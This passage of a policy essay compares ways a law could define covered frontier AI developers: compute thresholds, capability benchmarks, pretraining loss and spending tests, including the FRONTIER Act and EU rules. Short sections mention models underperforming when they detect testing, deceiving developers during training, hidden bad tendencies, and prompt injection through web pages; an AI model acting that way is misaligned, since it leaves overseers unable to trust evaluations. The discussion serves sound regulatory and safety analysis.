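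Much of the argument over Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 depends on this difference. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that amount. But even a correct figure for the leading models would not settle where a law about catastrophic risk should set its threshold, because a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one.

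### Which operations count?

A threshold also needs rules about what to count, and these can matter as much as the number itself.

One difficulty is synthetic data, which is training data written by another model. Suppose L uses an older model with a trillion active weights to write practice problems and solutions. Writing each token takes about two operations per weight, because the weights aren't being updated, so writing 50 trillion tokens takes 10^26 operations. L keeps the best tenth, adds 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trains a new model with 500 billion active weights on the resulting 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^25 operations. If L must also count the operations used to write the synthetic text it kept, the total is 7 × 10^25. If it must count those used to write all the synthetic text, the total is 1.6 × 10^26, which puts the new model over the American threshold.

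A recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention data. In California, L could reasonably argue for the lowest of the three totals.

Training runs can also fail. If L abandons a run after 3 × 10^25 operations because of faulty data, and then completes a fresh one with 9 × 10^25, it has used 1.2 × 10^26 in all. It seems reasonable to leave the abandoned run out of the count, because it contributed nothing to the finished weights. What to count is less clear if L resumed from a copy saved halfway through the first run. A lab may also release a model and then continue pretraining it, as Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the first release used 8 × 10^25 operations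 and the next used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, only the second is a frontier model, even if the two are much alike.

Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly. The model makes many attempts at each task, and other models may grade them, before the trainers adjust its weights. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the graders' operations count. Under Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series, the total would exceed 10^26 operations if later training used more than 37% as much compute as pretraining. For a model of that size, counting the graders' operations could therefore determine whether it crosses the threshold.

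The state laws count an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation equally, but chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov puts the speed difference between the two formats at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips. On older chips it was usually about two. Two training runs could therefore use the same Rubin chips for the same number of days and differ more than fourfold in their operation counts.

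None of these thresholds counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer its users. This has become a serious omission, because reasoning models often do better when they work on a problem for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when labs turned to such models and to reinforcement learning. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks that a regulator would have to read those words quite broadly to include the compute used for answering. A better rule would be hard to write, because that amount varies from one question to the next and customers often choose it after release.

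### The dispute over SB 1047

California debated a similar question in September 2024. SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. While the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that came close to the larger o1 in competition mathematics. Critics of the bill argued that a model like this would fall below the threshold, and that the industry was already making the bill outdated. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

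The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, according to the legislature's summary. But the agency could have changed only the compute threshold. The bill fixed the cost thresholds, including one of $10 million for fine-tuned models, and adjusted them only for inflation. A capable model that was cheap to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

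SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics in 2024 correctly predicted that some capable models would fall below it. They expected this to happen because of reasoning models, but training that needs less compute has also contributed.

### What happens below the line

A company needs only one model trained with more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer. If Mythos or Fable exceeds that threshold, Anthropic qualifies even though most of its models fall below it.

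It does affect what Anthropic has to do about those models, because California's transparency and incident reports cover only frontier models, as Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains. Catastrophic risk, which the safety framework and whistleblower protections address, is also defined as a risk that a frontier model creates.

Suppose that a year after finishing M, L trains a model, N, with 2 × 10^25 operations, and N can do everything M can. L is still a frontier developer because of M, but it need not publish a transparency report on N. If L loses control of N and someone is injured as a result, California's incident rule does not apply. A rival lab that trains a model just like N, and has never trained anything larger, has no duties under the act. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so whoever sold N or the rival's model there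 would have the full duties for systemic risk.

McCandlish gave a real example of the gap. According to IT之家, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

Legislators could close part of the gap without adding a new trigger. The company-wide statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would cover N, because L has already trained M, but it still would not cover L's rival.

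### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can be useful even if compute is a poor measure of capability. The great majority of software companies never train a model with anywhere near 10^25 operations, so they can easily know in advance that the law does not apply to them. Legislators can then apply a more exact test to the few companies that remain.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed such a combination in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026) estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both conditions.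 McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, reasoning that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds.

Sacks warns that the resulting bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The compute condition alone might do so, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier for M. The financial condition would exempt start-ups, but it would also exempt L, whose revenue and spending are both too low, even though M is far over the compute threshold.

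A threshold can also be changed, though some laws make this harder than others. Caputo notes that the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep its criteria in line with the technology. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, but the Department of Technology invites public comment on them on its web page about the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Speed matters because algorithms keep improving. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for about 15 months of that progress, and SB 53 had already been in force for 11 months by December 2026.

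California may come to rely less on its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's office announced recommendations for a stronger state law, including baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If "all" is meant literally, the basic duties would no longer depend on the threshold, which would matter only for any extra duties placed on the largest developers.

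Forecasts of how many models will cross the threshold now look uncertain. Baker Botts cite a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030, if trends continued. The disclosure suggests that some developers can stay near the frontier without runs of that size, so the number of models above the threshold could grow more slowly than the number of highly capable models. But the largest runs are probably still growing. Anthropic has postponed its big pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the American threshold. A compute threshold should still identify developers with runs that large for some time, but it will miss a lab whose largest model is N.

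## Can a law pick out developers by testing what their models can do?

A capability trigger would apply a law to every model that can do certain things, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It would therefore cover a rival that trains efficiently enough to stay below a compute threshold. None of the three American state laws has such a trigger. The EU has a version of one, and the US government uses another for a voluntary programme.

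### What a law could measure

The most direct trigger is a test for a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. A law could apply to any model that raises the rate by more than a set amount.

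A law could also use a score on an index that combines many tests, or cover any model within a set distance of the best one available. Or it could let an official designate models one at a time, with test results as part of the evidence.

The EU's AI Act relies on designation and measures models partly against one another. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Read strictly, this covers only models as capable as the leading ones, and the threshold rises as more capable models are released. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have such capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to prove it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative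 or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII of the act lists seven criteria for this decision. Three concern what went into the model: the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Two concern what the model can do: the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern its reach: its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of registered end-users. The annex sets no capability threshold, so L could not tell from the text whether the Commission would designate a cheap but capable model. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed, but only after six months.

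The American executive order of 2 June 2026 relies more purely on capability to determine which models it covers. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Since the benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, a model that could design pathogens but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

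On paper, qualifying as a covered model has few consequences. The government may get access to the model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), but the framework is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or clearance. Practice may be stricter. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, officials are in effect designating models without published rules.

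Keeping a benchmark classified prevents developers from training their models on its questions. But it also prevents them from running the benchmark themselves, so they cannot find out in advance whether a model will count. That is tolerable in a voluntary programme, but if a law imposed fines, developers could fairly complain that they could not know whether it applied to them.

### Proposals that test capability but do not use it as a trigger

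OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most advanced models before release. Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision commentary with the same title, points out that the blueprint never defines the threshold at which a developer enters this regime. Without a defined threshold, nobody can tell whether the evaluations would spare start-ups or burden any that reached the frontier.

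ARI's plan is more exact. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Capability matters only once a developer is covered, when its safety framework must say which test results, in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, would require it to act. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a "workable capabilities-based definition" with CAISI's help.

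In both proposals, then, capability tests determine what a developer has to do, while something else determines who counts as one. This is an easier use for a test, because the regulator can order a better test if a covered developer's is poor, but may never notice a developer that a poor legal trigger misses. Khan also notes that two of the risks central to OpenAI's blueprint have no accepted measure yet: loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

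### How an index turns many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known candidate for a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The idea is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from whatever results exist. In the version that Ho and colleagues set out, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

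s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because capability and difficulty are on the same scale, a model does not have to take every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, and evaluators can add harder tests without starting again. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

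The scores that such a law would rely on are estimates. Suppose a law had applied to models scoring at least 150 at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, it would have covered GPT-5.1, which scored 150.25, but not Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.93. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 146.6 to 152.6, so the difference between the two scores was far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

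Which models a law covers also depends on the tests it uses. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and about 146.8 on Epoch AI's, so a threshold of 148 would cover o3 only if the law used Anthropic's version.

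A trigger based on distance from the best model is even more sensitive to such choices. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's list with a score of 154. A rule covering every model within five points of that score would have applied to seven models from three companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A ten-point rule would have applied to 20 entries from seven companies, three of them Chinese, though some entries were versions of the same model.

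A ten-point gap also may not always represent the same difference in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra point represents the same amount of improvement. This undermines a rule based on the distance between scores, because the band that legislators chose might cover a much larger or smaller difference in capability as scores rose. A fixed threshold can still work, because it only requires that more capable models score higher.

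### Pretraining loss

Labs can measure one thing before a model has learned to follow instructions. Pretraining loss is the average surprise of a freshly pretrained model at text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

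On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry and published OpenAI's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also suggested "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

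That range is narrow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Models would take 11 months to pass through the range at the earlier rate but only about seven weeks at the recent one, leaving a regulator little time to act.

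Pachocki proposed a voluntary limit on development, not a legal definition. But a legislator could use the same number as a trigger, and most of the objections would still apply.

In a reply for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the data and described three drawbacks. The most serious is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

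| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which was clearly more capable. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

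The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a lab could easily avoid a limit by making its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as an unusual choice of training data, might be hard to tell apart from ordinary research decisions.

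The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A trigger would create the same incentive, but a weaker one, because a lab that crossed it would face paperwork and audits rather than a halt. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) relays another worry about limits, that labs would use the wait to find better training methods.

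Comparing labs is also awkward because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,300, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range that Pachocki singled out. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and OpenAI researchers quickly replied that this is not hard to do. Larsen and colleagues likewise think that a third party could prepare a shared set of test text fairly easily.

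Even then, ranking models by perplexity might be misleading. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always score better on perplexity, because the score also depends on how confident each model is.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a wider scheme, partly because companies could amend the standard after adopting it. Kaplan would rather track a capability score taken after all training, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For deciding whom a law covers, the score after training seems the best of these because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning and does not depend on how a company splits its text, though it is also the last to become available.

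### Duties that would start too late

A developer cannot test a model before it exists. If a law's duties begin only when a test shows that the model is capable enough to be covered, the developer may already have trained it on dangerous data and stored the weights on a poorly protected server. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding this problem by regulating the company instead of the model.

Forecasts based on scaling laws were the original case for compute thresholds, and they help somewhat here too. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But o1 and o3 outscored GPT-4o by 15 to 22 points with nearly the same loss, so a forecast from pretraining loss could be far too low.

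L could also test saved copies of M during training, and a law could start the duties once a copy came within a safe margin of the threshold. The objection does not apply to rules about releasing or using a model, which can wait until the model is finished, as long as it is tested before its first use. ARI would define deployment to include use inside the company, because a model may reach a dangerous level there before any customer sees it.

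### The incentive not to test

If a law applies only to models that have passed a test, the cheapest course for a developer may be to run no test. Suppose that the duties would cost L $10 million, that a proper test costs $1 million, and that L thinks M has a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. Testing then has an expected cost of

$1 million + 0.6 × $10 million = $7 million

and not testing costs nothing.

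Legislators can reverse this by making the duties apply unless a test shows that they should not. If L does not test, it now pays the full $10 million. Testing still has an expected cost of $7 million, so L will test. With these figures, testing is cheaper as long as L puts the chance of crossing the threshold below 90%. Above that, L will not test, but this does no harm because L has to carry out the duties anyway.

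Such a presumption needs a threshold, or every software company would have to prove that its models were harmless. The threshold can be training compute, as in the EU, where the presumption applies above 10^25 operations. Below that, a provider gains nothing by testing, and the Commission itself has to determine which models to designate.

As a further safeguard, ARI's plan combines tests of models with standing examinations of developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold and the company has done nothing about it, and examiners can find companies that never ran the tests. Examinations work only for developers that the law already covers.

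### Models that score below their ability

A presumption gives L a reason to test M, but also a reason to test it badly, for example by giving it too little time to reason or leaving out the tools it would have in normal use. Scores depend on such settings. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-5.2's result at the model's highest level of effort, and Claude Opus 4.5's with an allowance of 32,000 tokens for thinking. A law with a threshold score would have to specify the test conditions or let the regulator set them.

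A poor test result may also come from the model itself, which may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. A poor result therefore shows only that the testers did not get the model to show the ability.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors carry out "elicitation", a short round of extra training meant to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. It should also help when the model itself is holding back, but nobody can be sure that it has brought out everything. Legislators could allow for this by setting the threshold somewhat below the level of ability that worries them. The law would then cover a few harmless models, and whether that is acceptable depends on how demanding its duties are.

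Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, short of deliberate sabotage. This is a reason to collect both the loss and test scores, since a model with a very low loss and a mediocre test score would deserve closer examination.

### When everyone passes

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that developers used to show that their models were not dangerous by pointing to tests the models failed, but that by early 2026 even METR's suite of long software tasks was becoming too easy for this purpose.

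The formula for the index shows why. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope (a) of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, one at 170 scores 98%, and one at 180 scores 99.8%. The last two models are as far apart in capability as the first two, but a few badly worded questions could hide the difference between their scores.

Because the newest models all get nearly everything right on this benchmark, it can't show how far their abilities extend, which also weakens a rule based on distance from the best model. This matters much less for a fixed threshold. If a law applies from 150 upwards, the benchmark still separates models at 140, which score 12%, from models at 160. The law would need new tests only if legislators moved the threshold or the answers leaked into training data.

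### Who gets to run the tests

Someone outside the company has to be able to test the model, or at least check the company's own results. Khan notes that a government has assets no lab can match, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise. But Khan adds that testing a frontier model also requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and the developers' own skilled staff, none of which the US government currently has. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, and CAISI could not block a release in any case.

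Having access to a company does not guarantee that an evaluator can publish its evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A regulator could work under the same terms, and a rival that wanted to know why the law covered it and not Anthropic would then have to trust the regulator's judgment.

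Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would make a capability trigger easier to apply to Anthropic, but not to a lab that refuses such access or one that the regulator has never heard of. Lack of access is least of a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, but only after release.

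### M and an equally able model trained with a tenth of the compute

Suppose M scores 155 on the index and is the best model in the world when L finishes it. About 15 months later, a rival lab trains a model, Q, with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of what M took. This reduction assumes the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate. Q also scores 155 and matches M on every test of dangerous abilities. If the frontier has risen by 15.5 points a year, the rate that Forecasting AI Futures reports for Anthropic's models before a recent acceleration, the best model by then scores about 175.

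| Trigger | M | Q |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations (US states) | Covered | Not covered |
| More than 10^25 operations (EU presumption) | Covered | Covered, but only just |
| ARI's compute and spending conditions | Covered | Not covered |
| Fixed index score of 150 | Covered | Covered |
| Within ten points of the best model | Covered at first, not 15 months later | Never covered |
| Classified cyber benchmarks (US executive order) | Same result as Q | Same result as M |

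A fixed score or a test of dangerous abilities treats M and Q alike, which is the main appeal of a capability trigger. The relative rule doesn't cover Q, so it would suit a law about the leading companies better than one about dangerous models. A loss threshold might also treat the two models differently. If the rival had built Q from a weaker base model and made up the difference with reinforcement learning, Q would have a higher loss than M but the same abilities.

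ARI's plan might not cover Q even after the regulator adopted a capability-based definition. At the prices assumed earlier, training M cost about $167 million and training Q about $17 million. The rival would still fall short of the $100 million condition unless it spent a good deal on other models.

### From a tested model to a responsible party

Even if a test shows that M is dangerous, it doesn't determine whether L, I or somebody else has to act. The rules that use capability all rely on a separate criterion to decide that. In the EU, the duties for a designated model fall on its provider, while ARI's plan, like the states, assigns them to whoever trained it.

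Capability triggers also raise a difficulty that compute thresholds do not, because a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, while its training compute is the same whoever uses it. Suppose M fails a hacking test on its own but passes once a customer connects it to a program that lets it run code, read the errors and try again. If M is tested as L delivered it, nobody has any duties, but if it is tested with the best tools available, L may owe duties because of software that it did not write and has never seen.

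## Can a law pick out developers by what they spend?

Compute thresholds and capability tests both begin with a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends enough on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, also uses spending, but only for companies that have already passed a compute threshold. The bill would treat Lab L as a large developer, which California's law does not.

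### Risks that do not come from one model

Some of the worst failures at an AI company may have little to do with the properties of any model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about models cannot deal with them. If a foreign government steals a lab's unpublished training method, it can build powerful models of its own, and no test of the lab's models would have revealed the weakness. A lab might also fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures.

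Other risks arise when models work together. In one example, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could be dangerous. A company might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with far less compute than any legal threshold. If a company uses a model in-house to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends on its strategy, staff and other software.

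Faults can spread within a company too. If a lab uses a model with hidden bad tendencies to train its next model or to watch for intruders, the fault affects much more than the model where it began.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs largely one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and, once shipped, rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe financial product risky overnight. After release, an AI model faces new attacks, such as instructions hidden in web pages that make it reveal a user's data. If hundreds of millions of people rely on the model, an attack could do great harm even if the model has no dangerous abilities.

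The comparison works well while L sells access to M over the internet, because L can watch for attacks and change the model. It works less well if L publishes the weights, because the downloaded copies are then more like a shipped drug, and a regulator who supervises L can do little about them.

Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found. It would also report any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, even if it doesn't call the result a new model.

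### A billion dollars a year

Under the paper's sample wording for a trigger, a company would be a "covered frontier developer" if it had spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. Because plans count, the law would apply to a newly funded lab before it had trained anything. L, which spends an average of $500 million a year, would be outside it.

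Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a legislator could count spending on compute alone or combine several conditions. They expect any such trigger to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. A high figure would also exempt start-ups and let a government with few AI experts focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

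A spending trigger also gives a company no reason to avoid testing its models. It gives a company just over the threshold only a weak reason to spend less. If the duties cost $10 million, the figure assumed earlier for L, few labs would cancel $100 million of research to avoid them.

The main practical difficulty is deciding what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds on this ground, but spending thresholds need detailed rules too. A company might spend $1.6 billion in a year on chips that it uses both to train models and to answer customers. If it attributes 60% of that cost to research, the total is $960 million and the law does not apply, but at 65% the total is $1.04 billion and it does. A lab with cheap electricity and lower salaries could also do as much research as a covered rival while staying below the threshold.

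### When small companies can build dangerous models

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies that spend far less. Model Q, the rival's model from the previous section, matched M about 15 months later, and its training run cost about $17 million. Even if the rival spent ten times that amount on failed experiments and salaries, its total spending would be far below $1 billion.

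Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating the largest companies might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose further risks, such as skillfully deceiving their developers during training. They suggest that a separate law could cover smaller firms if only a manageable number were building the dangerous models, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long.

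Beyond that, they see mostly unattractive choices. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is a good reason to keep watching the leading companies. But spending can't be the only trigger for a law against catastrophic misuse, because such a law would have to cover Q's maker. They also answer the worry that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries, by pointing to existing legal rules for treating related companies as one.

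### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of any tiers below it.

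| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or initiated the training of, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report on each new model it deploys; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
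| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the licensed body assesses whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

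The revenue and spending tests include affiliates and cover the 36 months before the first day of each calendar month. The $1 billion spending threshold therefore averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and the revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year.

The bill counts costs that a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, however its accountants treat them. If a lab buys $1.2 billion of chips for training and writes off the cost evenly over six years, its accounts will show an expense of only $600 million in the first three years, but the bill counts the full $1.2 billion.

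Free compute may not count, however. If L had received $600 million of computing time from I at no charge, L would have spent only $900 million of its own money and could argue that it was not large. The $600 million would count only if I was L's affiliate and had itself incurred that cost. New York's abandoned test avoided this problem by valuing compute at market prices.

Because the 36-month period keeps moving, a developer can also leave a tier. Suppose L has spent $500 million in each of the past three years and now cuts its spending to $300 million a year. After two and a half years, its 36-month total falls below $1 billion and L is no longer large, even if it still uses M every day. It remains a frontier developer because it trained M.

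### Compute still comes first

The FRONTIER Act does not cover a company that has never trained or started to train a model above 10^26 operations, however much the company spends. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using that much compute in one run, such a developer could spend $5 billion a year on AI and have no obligations under the bill, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover it.

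The compute condition is useful because the bill's definition of spending covers all kinds of AI. A carmaker could easily reach $1 billion by working on self-driving software. The compute condition excludes it unless it also trains a very large general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan address the same problem by limiting which research counts, but their wording would require a regulator to judge what a company is trying to build.

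Compute also limits what a covered company must do. The safety framework has to apply to each of the developer's frontier models, and the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier model. As in California, L would therefore not have to produce a transparency report on N, its later and equally capable model. Covered companies must report the theft of a frontier model's weights but not the theft of a training method, though the latter was one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reasons for regulating companies.

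Ball and Ramakrishnan think a compute trigger with duties covering the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the reverse, using money to rank companies but attaching most of their duties to particular models. It therefore still needs criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model, which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, has 180 days to write.

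### A lab with nothing to sell

A developer must meet both money tests to count as large, so a lab that has spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing does not qualify. It still has the basic duties and, unlike a small developer in New York or Illinois, would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for neglecting them.

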